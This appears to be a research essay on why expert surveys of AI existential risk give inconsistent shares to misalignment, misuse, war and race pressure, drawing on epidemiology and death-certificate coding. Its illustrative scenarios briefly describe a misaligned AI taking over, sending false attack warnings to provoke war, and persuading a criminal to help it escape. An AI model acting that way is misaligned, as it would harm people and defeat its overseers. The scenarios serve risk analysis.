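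Whether the case is also structural can depend on whether "the catastrophe" means this particular war or any war of the kind. It looks structural because without the rivalry the state would have finished its tests. But Shah and colleagues call a harm structural only if it would still have happened had a single person acted differently, or had a single AI system been better aligned or had stronger safeguards. A sounder system or a more sceptical president would have prevented this war, so it doesn't meet their definition. It is quite reasonable, though, to believe that with the rivalry still in place another system would have started another war a year or two later, and in that case a war of this kind would count as structural.

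### Structure as a perspective

Clarke and Jess Whittlestone discuss structural risk in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a blog post that builds on Zwetsloot and Dafoe. They had been confused about where structural risk ended and other kinds of risk began, and they concluded that looking for a border was a mistake.

Taking a structural perspective on a risk, they argue, means examining how incentives influence it, which can be done with any risk. Researchers who publish a powerful language model because their careers reward publication may be handing it to people who use it for mass disinformation. That is misuse, but it also has a structural cause. So does an accident that happens because an engineer skimped on safety when a rival was about to launch. If every risk can be examined this way, structural risks are not a separate category to measure against the others, and asking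 what proportion of AI risk is structural makes no more sense than asking what proportion of a country's history is economic.

Clarke and Whittlestone suggest asking how important structural causes are for a particular risk, or how much a change in incentives would reduce it compared with other measures. The answers don't have to add up to 100%, because improving incentives and improving AI systems might each prevent most of the same catastrophes.

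The organisers of the 2020 survey counted Part 1 as misalignment. Clarke and Whittlestone list the same story among risks with structural causes, because in it competent people without bad intentions hand over control to stay economically and militarily competitive. They also list AI that undermines nuclear deterrence, which would fall under war in the survey. To estimate how much weight the respondents gave to structural causes, a reader would have to add up portions of Part 1, war and "other scenarios", and the answers don't show how large each portion should be.

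Clarke and Whittlestone themselves give a simple reply in a footnote: people can define structural risks as those in which structural causes are especially important. People often define other categories this way. Doctors speak of genetic diseases, for example, and people understand roughly what they mean, even though every disease has both genetic and environmental causes. Clarke and Whittlestone ask only that people who define structural risks this way say so and accept that the boundaries will be vague.

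That seems fine for casual use but is harder to accept in a survey, because respondents have to put a number on the category. In the discussion under the post, Clarke considered a rule under which a disaster is an accident if it is mostly due to incompetence, misuse if mostly due to bad intent, and structural if mostly due to incentives, but then objected that it was unclear what "mostly" meant. In the war above, either removing the rivalry or repairing the system would have prevented the catastrophe. Two respondents could therefore agree on every fact in the story and still give different answers. One might say the rivalry mattered most because it would have caused trouble sooner or later whatever the engineers did. The other might pick the faulty system because rivalries are common and most don't end in nuclear war.

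"Mostly" works better for genetic diseases, because doctors can compare large numbers of people who have a gene with people who don't. An existential catastrophe can happen at most once, and afterward either no one would be left or the survivors would be in no position to make the comparison.

### Krueger's objection to "accident versus misuse"

The AI researcher David Krueger objects to the older pair of labels for a different reason. Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, argues that neither word accurately describes how an existential catastrophe (the "x-risk" of the title) would come about. "Accident" suggests that the catastrophe was unpredictable, which excuses people who should have known better and in some cases did. "Misuse" suggests that someone destroyed the world on purpose, which hardly anyone wants to do. Krueger expects that somewhat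 selfish people will accept some risk to everyone in return for a large benefit to themselves, and thinks this happens by default with any technology that can seriously harm third parties, unless somebody regulates it.

Krueger also thinks the large majority of existential risk from AI is structural, like climate change, and recommends Clarke and Whittlestone's post as a primer on the subject. But Clarke and Whittlestone warn there against making such claims about proportions without a clear definition.

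Several readers thought Krueger had misunderstood the word "accident". Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, pointed out that people are often blamed for accidents. A presidential commission investigated "the accident at Three Mile Island", the partial meltdown at an American nuclear plant, and blamed many people. Rohin Shah, later lead author on Google DeepMind's safety plan, went further and said that when someone has deployed a product, "accident" tends to ascribe blame, as it did with the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. To Shah, "structural" was the word that sounded as if nobody in particular had done wrong. Krueger called this a good point but worried that talk of accidents makes people think developers need only be more careful, when incentives push them to be less careful.

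Much of this dispute is about connotations, but part of it concerns the categories themselves. Byrnes defended a distinction between an AI that kills everyone against the wishes of the people who switched it on and one that kills everyone because they wanted it to. Newcomers to the subject often assume that experts fear the second, and the distinction helps to correct them. Rob Bensinger, who ran the 2021 poll, proposed a tie-break for mixed cases. If someone tries to use an AI to become dictator but fails to align it, the result counts as an accident, because the person's intentions don't matter if the AI won't carry them out.

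The 2020 survey lacked a rule like Bensinger's, which would have counted the table's second case, the dictator who loses control, as misalignment. But someone more interested in stopping would-be dictators could just as well choose the opposite rule. Mixed cases would then count as misuse, and the share for misuse would rise even though nobody had changed their mind about what was likely to happen.

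The rule also leaves some scenarios uncovered. Byrnes described a war in which both sides use advanced AI, each system does what its generals want, and humanity dies in the crossfire. Byrnes didn't consider this an accident, since the systems behaved as intended, and didn't necessarily want to call either side a bad actor. Krueger replied that it would be odd to say the designers had intended such an outcome. Both agreed that accident and misuse aren't a good dichotomy for existential risk.

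Krueger's post includes a scale of culpability from criminal law, adapted from a slide by Henry Ashton. A commenter under Clarke and Whittlestone's post spells out a similar scale. Intent is at the top and corresponds roughly to misuse. Oblique intent is next, and means knowing that the harm will follow as a side effect. Recklessness means knowing that it might follow, and negligence means not knowing this when one should have. A true accident, at the bottom, is harm that nobody could have expected the person to foresee. Most of what Krueger fears falls between intent and true accident, a large range that "accident versus misuse" leaves out.

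These levels come close to a partition for one person and one harm, but a catastrophe usually involves more people. In the war above, the engineers may have been negligent, the minister who skipped the tests was reckless, and the president, who believed an attack was coming, may not have been at fault at all. We can use the scale to classify each person, but not to put the war as a whole in a single category.

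### Google DeepMind's four areas

Google DeepMind's safety plan defines its categories more carefully than the survey does, and it is the best evidence that careful definitions don't solve the problem. Under the same pairwise test, five of the six pairs among its four areas are separate, at least on paper. Mistakes differ from misalignment because the system doesn't know that it will cause harm, and from misuse because the user didn't ask for the harm. Structural harms differ from both misuse and misalignment because no human or AI intends them. They also differ from mistakes because they build up over a long time, whereas a mistake takes only a short sequence of outputs.

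The remaining pair, misuse and misalignment, overlap if Shah and colleagues' definition of misalignment is read literally. It then includes a system that knowingly goes against its developer's wishes by helping a hacker attack a power station, which is also a textbook case of misuse.

Even so, Shah and colleagues write that their list is "not a categorization" and that many concrete scenarios will be a mixture. This is consistent with the careful definitions, which apply to single causes of harm, because a scenario usually contains several causes. For example, a scenario in which a misaligned system persuades a criminal to help it escape falls under two categories, although each step clearly falls under one.

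### What counts as an AI catastrophe at all

The survey's boundary between AI catastrophes and all others was also a problem. The definition covered any existential catastrophe that humanity could have avoided if its development, deployment or governance of AI had "been otherwise". Soon after the results came out, a reader noticed how broad this is. Suppose nobody has built human-level AI by 2050, and a nuclear war destroys civilisation that year. If a well-built AI would have prevented the war, the catastrophe counts as "due to AI", because handling AI differently would have avoided it. An asteroid strike would presumably count too, if a better AI could have found a way to deflect it.

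Clarke and colleagues replied that they had meant to include such cases. They agreed that it was unclear whether respondents had read the question that way, and said the instructions should have explained it. Their best guess was that most participants hadn't thought of these cases and that the results were probably not much distorted. However, one respondent wrote that they remembered being unsure whether to include them.

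Another reader called it a really bad conflation, because one question now covered both too much use of AI and too little. These problems have opposite remedies, so a high number might be a reason to shut down AI research or to give it more money. The organisers replied that humanity could have avoided either catastrophe by making different decisions about AI, and that they had asked what might go wrong, not what to do about it.

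That is a fair defence of the total, but a weaker one of the shares. The war scenario requires that there would have been no catastrophe *without* developments in AI. The nuclear war of 2050 happens without them and is blamed on their absence, so it meets the survey's definition of an AI catastrophe but not its definition of war. It isn't misuse or misalignment either, since the AI in question doesn't exist. A respondent who wanted to count it could only put it under "other scenarios", the option with the highest median.

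## What a share means when a catastrophe needs several causes

Suppose a company releases an AI system before finishing its safety tests because a rival is about to launch. The system is misaligned and takes over. The company would have caught the problem with a few more months of testing, and the early release would have done no harm if the system had been aligned, so this catastrophe needed both the misalignment and the race. A respondent asked what share of the risk comes from misalignment must decide how to count such a case.

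### One hundred catastrophes

An invented example shows how much that decision matters. An expert imagines 100 equally likely AI catastrophes and has a firm view of which causes each one required. The four possible causes are misalignment, misuse, war and race pressure (competition that pushes companies or countries to cut corners). Only race pressure is a structural factor.

| What the catastrophe needed | Cases out of 100 |
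|---|---|
| Misalignment and race pressure | 40 |
| Misalignment alone | 10 |
| Misuse alone | 15 |
| Misuse and race pressure | 10 |
| War and race pressure | 15 |
| War and misalignment | 10 |

"Alone" means that nothing else on this list was necessary. The expert leaves out background conditions such as electricity and computers, which every one of these catastrophes also needed. In the cases of misuse and race pressure, terrorists might get hold of a model whose developer dropped the safeguards to launch sooner. In the cases of war and misalignment, a misaligned system might feed a government false warnings of an attack, leading the government to strike first. In all 75 cases with two causes, removing either one would have prevented the catastrophe, because the example assumes that no other cause would have produced the same result.

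### Three ways to count them

One rule assigns each case to its proximate cause, the last decisive event or action before the harm. In the 40 cases of misalignment and race pressure, the race comes first and the misaligned system does the damage, so all 40 go to misalignment. The ten cases of war and misalignment go to war because the government fired. Misalignment then gets 50%, misuse 25%, war 25% and race pressure 0%. Race pressure would get 0% under this rule even if all 100 catastrophes needed it, because competition causes harm through what it makes people do, so it is never the proximate cause.

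If the misaligned system in the last group had launched the missiles itself, the ten cases would count as misalignment instead, and the shares would be 60% for misalignment and 15% for war.

Another rule counts a case once for each of its but-for causes, the factors without which the catastrophe would not have happened. Misalignment was necessary in 40 + 10 + 10 = 60 cases, race pressure in 40 + 10 + 15 = 65, and misuse and war in 25 each. These shares add up to 175%.

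The expert could also divide each case equally among its necessary causes. A case that needed both misalignment and race pressure counts as half a case for each, and a case of misuse alone counts as a full case for misuse. Race pressure's share is then half of 65%, or 32.5%.

| | Proximate cause | Every but-for cause | Equal division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | 50% | 60% | 35% |
| Misuse | 25% | 25% | 20% |
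| War | 25% | 25% | 12.5% |
| Race pressure | 0% | 65% | 32.5% |
| Total | 100% | 175% | 100% |

All three columns reflect the same beliefs about the world, but they make race pressure look like no part of the problem, about a third of it, or the most common cause. Two experts who agreed about all 100 cases could give answers 65 percentage points apart, and readers would mistake this for a deep disagreement about competition.

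Some shares are much less sensitive to the rule. The misuse share varies only between 20% and 25%, because most catastrophes involving misuse need no other cause on the list. By contrast, the war share halves under equal division, because war never acts alone in this example. The choice of rule therefore matters most for causes that work through other causes, as structural factors nearly always do.

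### Why but-for shares add up to more than 100%

Epidemiologists have been getting totals like 175% for decades and have a standard explanation for them. The explanation rests on a model that Kenneth Rothman published in 1976. Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, define a sufficient cause as a minimal set of conditions and events that inevitably produces a disease. Each member of the set is a component cause, and because the set is minimal, it doesn't produce the disease if any component is missing. Epidemiologists draw each set as a pie cut into slices, and a case occurs when the last slice is in place.

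In their example, a head injury permanently disturbs someone's balance, and many years later that person falls on an icy path and breaks a hip. The shoes, the wind and the lack of a handrail may also have contributed. The head injury and the ice belong to the same pie even though they are years apart, and it makes no sense to ask which of them really broke the hip.

People still ask which cause was responsible, and they tend to pick whichever came last. Rothman and Greenland think this habit starts in childhood with things like light switches. A light also needs a bulb, sound wiring and power, but these are usually in place already, so people think of the switch as the only cause until the bulb burns out. The proximate rule follows the same habit. *The causal pie model*, a paper that recommends Rothman's approach to biologists, counts five things that household lighting needs (bulb, wire,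 switch, grid and power source) and concludes that the system contains "500% causality".

The example of the 100 catastrophes has six pies, one for each row of its first table. Race pressure is a slice in three of them. It can't cause a catastrophe on its own, but those three pies are incomplete without it. Catastrophe can also happen without race pressure, as it does in 35 of the 100 cases. *Assessing causality in epidemiology* traces this way of thinking to the philosopher J. L. Mackie, who defined a cause as a necessary part of a condition that is enough to bring about the result, though other conditions could have done so too.

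Scientists have made bad arguments by ignoring this overlap. In the 1970s, researchers at the US National Institutes of Health proposed in an unpublished paper that exposures at work caused as much as 40% of cancer. Many scientists thought this was too high. Some tried to refute it by adding up the percentages for smoking, diet, alcohol and other causes, which left much less than 40% for work. Rothman and Greenland call this rebuttal fallacious because it assumes that each cancer has a single cause. The 40% figure may well have been wrong, but if a worker who smoked and breathed asbestos got cancer, that case could count toward both the smoking and the workplace percentages.

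In the AI example, misalignment is necessary in 60% of catastrophes, misuse in 25%, and structural factors in 65%. Someone who heard only the first two figures might make the same mistake and conclude that structural factors can matter in at most 15%.

### The attributable fraction

Epidemiologists have a formula for a but-for share. They call it the attributable fraction, and it is the proportion of cases that would not have occurred had a given factor been absent. Levine (2006), in *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?*, defines it as follows:

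AF = [P(D) − P(D | not exposed)] / P(D)

P(D) is the probability of disease in the whole population over some period. P(D | not exposed) is the probability among people not exposed to the factor, which serves as an estimate of everyone's risk without the factor. Subtracting it from P(D) gives the risk that would disappear, and dividing the result by P(D) gives that risk as a fraction of the total.

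Rothman and Greenland illustrate this with made-up rates of head and neck cancer. Each year there is 1 case per 100,000 people who neither smoke nor drink, 3 among those who only drink, 4 among those who only smoke and 12 among those who do both. If the people who do both had never smoked, their rate would have been 3, so smoking accounts for 9 of their 12 cases, or 75%. If they had never drunk, their rate would have been 4, so alcohol accounts for 8 of the 12, or 67%. The two shares add up to 142%.

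The rates also show where the extra 42% comes from. Of the 12 cases, 1 would have happened anyway. On the simplest reading, smoking alone adds 3 (4 minus 1), drinking alone adds 2, and the other 6 needed both. The calculation attributes 3 + 6 cases to smoking and 2 + 6 to alcohol, so it counts those six twice.

To apply the formula to AI, imagine 1,000 possible futures, of which 100 end in the catastrophes of the example. The total risk is 10%. Without race pressure, 65 of the 100 catastrophes would not happen and the risk would fall to 3.5%, so

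AF(race pressure) = (0.10 − 0.035) / 0.10 = 65%

An epidemiologist can often estimate the second probability from people who don't smoke, but the respondent has to guess it.

The total of all the fractions has a simple meaning. Picture a grid with one row for each of the 100 catastrophes, one column for each cause, and a tick wherever the cause was necessary. Adding up the ticks in a column and dividing by 100 gives that cause's attributable fraction. Adding up the ticks in a row gives the number of necessary causes in that case. Both methods count the same ticks, so the fractions must add up to the average number of necessary causes per case:

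Sum of fractions = (25 × 1 + 75 × 2) / 100 = 1.75

The same is true of the cancer figures. One case has neither cause, five have one and six have both, which makes 17 ticks for 12 cases, or 1.42 per case. So a total above 100% shows how far the causes depend on one another. If every catastrophe needed exactly one cause from the list, the fractions would add up to 100% and all three rules would give the same answer.

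Columbia University's *Adjusted Attributable Fractions* notes a debate about whether the fractions from a single statistical model may add up to more than 100%. Those who accept such totals do so because several risk factors can contribute to one case.

A large fraction can explain little about what causes a disease. Levine notes that a researcher could treat being over 15 as a risk factor for breast cancer and report a fraction of 100%, which would explain nothing about the disease. More generally, the fraction grows as the definition of the exposure gets broader, provided the newly included people have a higher risk than those left out. Rothman and Greenland discuss a much-publicised claim from 1960 that environmental factors cause as much as 90% of cancer. They reply that if "environment" means everything that isn't genetic, the correct figure is 100%, and the figure for genes is also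 100%.

This matters for structural factors because people define them so broadly. The 65% in the example is a definite claim if "race pressure" means a specific contest between two companies to launch first. If the term covers any incentive that influenced anyone's decision, the figure will approach 100%, because almost everyone who builds an AI system has some incentive to do so.

### What equal division measures

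Equal division avoids the awkward total because each catastrophe counts once, however many causes share it. But the resulting numbers are harder to interpret. Ending the race would prevent 65% of catastrophes, and race pressure acted alone in none of them. Its 32.5% share matches neither figure because the expert chose to split cases in half.

Equal shares also depend on how many causes the expert counts. Suppose the expert decides to include computers after all, as a necessary cause of every case. Under the but-for rule, computers get 100% and the other four shares don't change. Under equal division, each case is split among one more cause, so computers get 37.5%, while misalignment and race pressure fall to about 22% each, misuse to 11% and war to 8%. Misalignment loses more than a third of its share even though no one has learned anything new about AI.

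Levine reports that Oscar Kempthorne's classic 1978 paper on nature and nurture objected to any attempt to divide causation numerically among factors that together determine an outcome. Kempthorne considered the results meaningless, both for understanding how the causes work and for judging the realistic effects of intervening. Rothman and Greenland likewise see no reasonable way to allocate part of a trait to genes and part to environment when it needs both. This criticism goes further than calling equal division imprecise, because if there is no true split to find, more evidence wouldn't help.

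Still, dividing each catastrophe equally among its listed causes is modestly useful as a bookkeeping rule. It counts each catastrophe once, treats the causes alike and gives structural factors some share. Someone who reports such shares only needs to state the rule and the list of causes.

### The most important cause

Many respondents probably work more informally and assign each case to whichever cause seems most important. Like the "mostly" rule that Clarke considered, this approach doesn't specify how to measure importance, and reasonable measures give different answers.

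In Rothman and Greenland's yellow shanks example, some strains of fowl develop yellow legs if they eat yellow corn, so a bird needs both the right genes and the right feed. A farmer who keeps several strains and gives them all yellow corn will see only one strain turn yellow and call the trait genetic. Another farmer, who keeps only the susceptible strain and feeds some birds yellow corn and others white, will attribute the trait to the feed. Both are right about their own farms, because each has identified the cause that varied there.

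Respondents who take competition for granted, like the yellow corn on the first farm, will likewise blame the misaligned system and not the race. For the 100 catastrophes, the choice of measure can reproduce the most extreme answers. Suppose respondents treat the rarer cause in each case, the one necessary in fewer of the 100 cases, as the most important because an unusual factor seems to explain more. Misalignment then gets 50%, misuse and war get 25% each, and race pressure gets nothing, the same as under the proximate rule. If they instead choose the more common cause, because removing it would prevent more catastrophes, race pressure gets 65%, misalignment 20%, misuse 15% and war nothing.

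Choosing explicit weights doesn't avoid the problem. County Health Rankings, which scores places in the United States, gives 40% of the weight to social and economic factors, 30% to health behaviours, 20% to clinical care and 10% to the physical environment. Its creators acknowledge that no set of weights is the correct one. *Pivoting from decomposing correlates to developing solutions* accepts such weights for ranking places, but says users should be open that the sizes reflect value judgements. It also warns that the weights don't measure how much each factor causes.

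### How death statistics choose one cause

Statisticians who count deaths have the same problem on a far larger scale. Their categories cover every disease without overlapping, but one person can have several diseases. Deaths in Australia in 2017 involved an average of 3.4 causes.

Statisticians who compile causes of death follow a fixed rule when a death has several causes. According to the World Health Organization's page *Cause of death*, an international conference agreed in 1948 that the main tables should use the *underlying* cause. This is the disease or injury "which initiated the train of morbid events leading directly to ...", or the circumstances of the accident or violence that produced the fatal injury.

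The doctor fills in a certificate with two parts. Part 1 lists the chain of events, with the immediate cause of death on the top line and each earlier cause on the line below. Part 2 gives other conditions that contributed. In one example from WHO's reference guide, a person trips on a carpet, breaks a hip and dies of pneumonia. The proximate rule would count this as a pneumonia death, but the international rule counts the trip as the cause. Public health measures work by breaking the chain, so it is useful to know where it began.

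If the expert with the 100 catastrophes followed a rule like this, the shares would be very different. Suppose the race comes first wherever it appears, and a misaligned system sets off the ten wars it is involved in. Race pressure would then get 65%, misalignment 20%, misuse 15% and war 0%, whereas the proximate rule gives race pressure 0% and war 25%. Both rules choose one cause for each case, so the shares add up to 100% either way.

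To apply the WHO rule, coders follow eight steps to find the starting point and up to four more to check whether another condition should replace it. Some of the results look odd, because the order in which a doctor lists two conditions can change the result for the same death. Suppose a certificate gives pneumonia on the top line, "hip fracture and heart failure" on the next, and both tripping on a carpet and coronary artery disease below. The coder traces the first-mentioned condition, hip fracture, back to the carpet. If the doctor writes "heart failure and hip fracture" instead, the coder traces heart failure back to the artery disease.

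The officials who run these systems know this. CDC's *Instructions for Classification of Underlying and Multiple Causes of Death* (2021), the manual for coders in the United States, calls the selection rules "somewhat arbitrary". It tells coders to ask the doctor for clarification where possible, and otherwise to apply the rules anyway. WHO asks countries not to correct apparent errors on their own, because their figures would no longer be comparable with other countries' figures. If everyone follows the same rule, researchers can still see whether deaths from a disease are rising, even if the rule is slightly wrong.

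### Keeping the other causes

Death statistics also keep the causes that the rule leaves out. An American death record can list up to twenty causes besides the underlying one, according to CDC's *About Multiple Cause of Death, 2018-2024, Single Race*, so researchers can recount the same deaths in another way.

Bishop, Moreno-Betancur and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying cause-related mortality in Australia, incorporating multiple causes*, did this for the whole country. They compared three methods on deaths registered from 2015 to 2017. The first used only the underlying cause. The second counted a death under every cause listed on the certificate. The third gave the underlying cause half the weight and divided the other half equally among the contributing conditions in Part 2 of the certificate. The table gives some of their results as age-adjusted deaths per 100,000 people.

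| | Underlying cause only | Any mention | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ischaemic heart disease | 73.3 | 135.8 | 63.5 |
| Lung cancer | 32.8 | 35.7 | 27.1 |
| Hypertension | 2.2 | 76.4 | 12.5 |

High blood pressure isn't among the twenty leading causes by the usual method, but it ranks fourth when every mention counts and tenth when the weights are applied. Like race pressure in the invented example, it does most of its harm through something else, such as a stroke or heart failure. Lung cancer is more like misuse, and its figures change much less between methods. The parallel isn't exact, because a mention on a certificate shows only that a doctor thought the condition played some part or followed from another one, not that the patient would have lived without it.

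Piffaretti, Moreno-Betancur and colleagues (2016) also used equal division in *Quantifying cause-related mortality by weighting multiple causes of death*, applying it to all deaths in France in 2010. If a death certificate listed five conditions, they assigned a fifth of the death to each. They also tried the half-weight method that Bishop and colleagues later used. Deaths from infectious diseases were 22% higher than in the official figures under equal division and 14% lower under the half-weight method, so the choice of weights determined whether the official figures seemed too low or too high.

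Piffaretti and colleagues admit that giving half the weight to the underlying cause is subjective, but say the same of giving it all the weight, as official statistics do. They recommend trying several weights to see how much the results change. *Multiple cause of death during the COVID-19 pandemic*, a study of Colombia and Brazil, also uses the half-weight method, because the method gives priority to the underlying condition and still counts each person once.

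### What the AI surveys leave out

The 2020 survey had no general rule of this kind. Its two exclusion clauses settled a few overlaps, but respondents had to decide for themselves how to count other mixed cases. Nobody recorded those decisions, so no one can recount the answers as Bishop and colleagues recounted the death certificates.

Clarke and colleagues advised readers to treat their results only as "signposts" to the scenarios that people find most plausible. This is reasonable, since a scenario with a high average deserves attention under any of the rules. But the survey can't show, for example, that one scenario accounts for 15% of the risk and another for 18%, because changing the rule can move a share by much more than three points.

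The same goes for comparisons between surveys. WHO warns that comparing mortality figures from different places or times is misleading unless everyone used the same methods. If one survey finds a structural share of 10% and a later one finds 30%, the experts may have become more worried about competition, or more of them may now count competition as a cause in cases they used to attribute to misalignment.

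### Why a forced total doesn't help

Requiring the answers to add up to 100% doesn't solve the problem. It stops respondents from entering the but-for shares as they are, because those add up to 175%, but it doesn't determine what they should enter instead. The proximate rule, equal division and the first-cause rule from death statistics all produce shares that add up to 100%, yet they give race pressure 0%, 32.5% and 65% respectively.

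Some respondents will think in but-for terms and then scale their answers down to total 100%. Dividing each but-for share by 1.75 gives about 34% for misalignment, 37% for race pressure and 14% each for misuse and war. These figures are close to those from equal division, but the top two causes have changed places. A respondent in a hurry might instead keep the numbers they feel sure about and subtract the excess from whichever cause comes last on the form.

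Shares that sum neatly can also look more meaningful than they are. *On the Unfairness of the 'Fair-share Principle' for Health Research* criticises the Global Burden of Disease, a worldwide study of illness and death, for assigning each unit of lost health to a single cause. This makes the causes look independent, as though removing one would remove exactly the loss assigned to it. A pie chart of AI risk gives the same impression. In the example, a reader who saw race pressure at 32.5% would expect ending the race to prevent about a third of the catastrophes, but it would prevent almost two-thirds.

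A survey can get shares that add up to 100% without choosing among these rules by asking about combinations of causes. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* does this for disease, calculating how much each class of causal pie contributes, with a total of exactly 100%. The AI equivalent is the first table in the example, where "misalignment and race pressure" has its own line, at 40%. A reader can work out the shares under every rule described here from those six numbers and the order of events in each group, but can't recover the six numbers from a single set of shares.

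The drawback of asking about each combination of causes is the effort it would take. Four causes can combine in fifteen ways, and the median respondent in 2020 rated their certainty at 2 out of 6 with only six options to consider.

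## Surveys that ask for separate probabilities or one main cause

A survey can also ask for the probability of each risk separately. The answers then don't have to add up to 100%, so if a catastrophe needed both a misaligned system and a race, a respondent can count it in full under each. But readers can't convert the answers into shares unless they know how much the risks overlap.

### Twenty-four risks, one at a time

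Saeri and colleagues ran their Delphi study in three rounds, in September, October and November 2025, and published the results in June 2026. The experts gave ratings in the first round and could add their reasons. In each later round, they started from a form that already contained their earlier answers. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

To qualify, an expert needed two years in a relevant job or three substantial research contributions. The organisers invited people from their own database, asked participants to nominate colleagues and let others nominate themselves. They acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be more worried than other experts.

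The 24 risks come from the AI Risk Repository, which by then covered 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks. The 24 range from toxic content and loss of privacy to weapons and AI systems that pursue their own goals. The experts rated severity only for risks within their expertise, so each risk's severity figures come from a different group of people. Only 34 claimed expertise in environmental harm, compared with 163 for the difficulty of understanding how AI systems reach decisions.

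The research group MIT FutureTech led the study with the University of Queensland. For the main question, they asked experts "how likely is each of the following levels of harm to occur" from a given risk between 2025 and 2030, assuming business as usual, meaning that organisations and governments take no extra measures against AI risks. The experts then answered again, assuming cost-effective measures were in place.

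For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. Each of the 24 questions is therefore a constant-sum question about severity. The points given for one risk don't limit those for another, so an expert who gives 20 points to a catastrophe from cyberattacks has 80 left for milder outcomes from cyberattacks and a separate 100 for misalignment.

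The table gives the business-as-usual averages for the five risks that Saeri and colleagues report as the most severe.

| Risk | People claiming expertise | Probability of catastrophe by 2030 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% | 16.9% to 26.4% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% | 15.1% to 27.5% |
| Power centralization | 80 | 18.0% | 12.1% to 24.8% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 16.6% | 12.0% to 21.6% |
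| False information | 71 | 12.8% | 8.9% to 18.1% |

The intervals show roughly how far each average might move with a different sample of similar experts. They overlap so much that we can't tell the order of the top four.

Saeri and colleagues ranked the risks by mean severity, and these five aren't the five with the highest probability of catastrophe, either. Mean severity scores outcomes from 1 for negligible to 5 for catastrophic and weights each score by the outcome's probability. In an example from MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*, a page that charts the results, an expert who puts 20% on negligible harm, 30% on minor, 30% on substantial, 15% on severe and 5% on catastrophic gives the risk a mean severity of 2.55.

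A risk can therefore have a high chance of catastrophe and still miss the top five if many experts think it may well cause little or no harm. This seems to have happened to misalignment. Saeri and colleagues report that cost-effective measures would cut its probability of catastrophe by 8 points to 9%, so the business-as-usual figure must have been about 17%, well above the figure for false information. According to an AI-written summary of comments that the experts saw in the third round, some thought misalignment unlikely but potentially "rapidly catastrophic", while others found it implausible with current kinds of AI. A news story that lists only the five most severe risks will leave out the kind of scenario that made up half of the median respondent's total in 2020.

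### A broad definition of catastrophe

The experts had a chart that defined each level of harm in ten areas. Besides the thresholds for deaths and financial loss, the catastrophic level included a power failure across several countries, a global collapse of democracy and a "total surveillance state". If a risk could cause several types of harm, the experts were supposed to rate it by the worst one. A cyberattack that cost $120 billion and killed nobody would therefore count as catastrophic, the same level as human extinction.

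Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold at $10 billion. They raised it after six people tested the survey, because some of the risks already cause more than $10 billion in damage a year. The change left a gap in the scale, since a $50 billion loss is now too large for "severe" and too small for "catastrophic". They also concede that the thresholds may not be equally severe across areas. A permanent authoritarian regime, for example, might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

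Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported the result as a one-in-five chance that AI would either acquire dangerous weapons abilities or do harm on a scale that might kill millions. But an expert who was thinking of money or privacy could have given 20% while expecting no deaths. Axios also appears to join the top two risks with an "or", although each has a probability of about one in five by itself. The chance of at least one of them would be higher, unless the two nearly always occur together.

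### One catastrophe under several headings

The two risks may well occur together, because their definitions overlap. Saeri and colleagues say that harm belongs under weapons and cyberattacks if it requires a human to wield AI as a weapon, and under dangerous capabilities if it could equally result from misuse, misalignment or accident. They admit that the two "overlap in practice", and that an AI system that helps make a bioweapon plausibly belongs in both. The definitions that the experts read don't include this rule, and the one for dangerous capabilities mentions weapons development and cyber-offence. An expert who gave each risk 20% may have been thinking of the same attack both times.

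This also makes it hard to compare the study with surveys that use the usual four kinds of scenario. The study's entries for weapons and cyberattacks are mostly misuse, its entry for competition is structural, and misalignment has its own entry. War has no entry, though the one for weapons includes autonomous weapons. Dangerous capabilities, the risk with the highest figure, covers harm from malicious people, misaligned systems and plain failures, so nobody can tell how much of its 21.5% belongs to misuse and how much to misalignment.

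In their supplement, Saeri and colleagues say the list was designed to be mutually exclusive, which seems to contradict their remark about overlap. The explanation is probably that the list was first used to sort entries in a database. The Repository's creators put each documented risk under the single most relevant heading, which works well for database entries, but a real catastrophe could still involve three of the headings at once.

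Competition overlaps with the other risks almost by definition. The experts read that a race makes developers more likely to release unsafe and error-prone systems, which would then cause the harm. Burnham, in *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, quotes Peter Slattery, who co-wrote the study and calls competition "an instrumental risk that creates other risks". If he is right, nearly every catastrophe counted in the 16.6% should also appear under another heading, such as weapons or misalignment.

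Asking for separate probabilities helps here because competition can get its own figure without reducing the one for misalignment. In a constant-sum survey, respondents who classify scenarios by proximate cause might give competition nothing. But the question refers only to harm "from" competition and doesn't specify which cases count, so experts with the same view of the future could still give very different figures.

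### The chance of at least one catastrophe

Saeri and colleagues didn't ask their experts how likely it is that at least one of these catastrophes will happen, but the published figures set limits on that probability.

Imagine one expert who holds all five averages in the table, and 1,000 equally likely futures. Dangerous capabilities lead to catastrophe in 215 of them, weapons and cyberattacks in 210, power centralization in 180, competition in 166 and false information in 128. At one extreme, the four smaller groups of futures all lie inside the largest, so that nothing else ever goes wrong unless dangerous capabilities do too. Only 215 futures then contain a catastrophe. At the other extreme, no future belongs to two groups, and the number is 215 + 210 + 180 + 166 + 128 = 899. So

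21.5% ≤ P(at least one of the five) ≤ 89.9%

In general, the lower limit is the largest single probability, and the upper limit is the sum of all of them, or 100% if the sum is greater.

If the five risks were independent, the expert could multiply the chances of avoiding each one:

1 − (0.785 × 0.790 × 0.820 × 0.834 × 0.872) ≈ 63%

The true figure for this expert is probably lower than 63%. It would be higher only if one kind of catastrophe made the others less likely, and it's hard to see why a disastrous cyberattack would reduce the risk from false information. It's much easier to see why these catastrophes would go together. Weak regulation could allow several of them, and a single attack could count as two or three. How much lower the figure should be depends on the overlap, which the survey didn't ask about.

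The problem gets worse when all 24 risks are included. Saeri and colleagues report that all of them exceed 5% and 18 are at least 10%. The five in the table add up to 89.9%, misalignment adds about 17 points and governance failure about 14. The other eleven that reach 10% add at least 110 points, and the remaining six at least 30. The total is at least about 260%, so the upper limit on the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 is 100%. That chance would be over 90% if the risks were independent, and could be as low as 21.5% if they overlapped completely.

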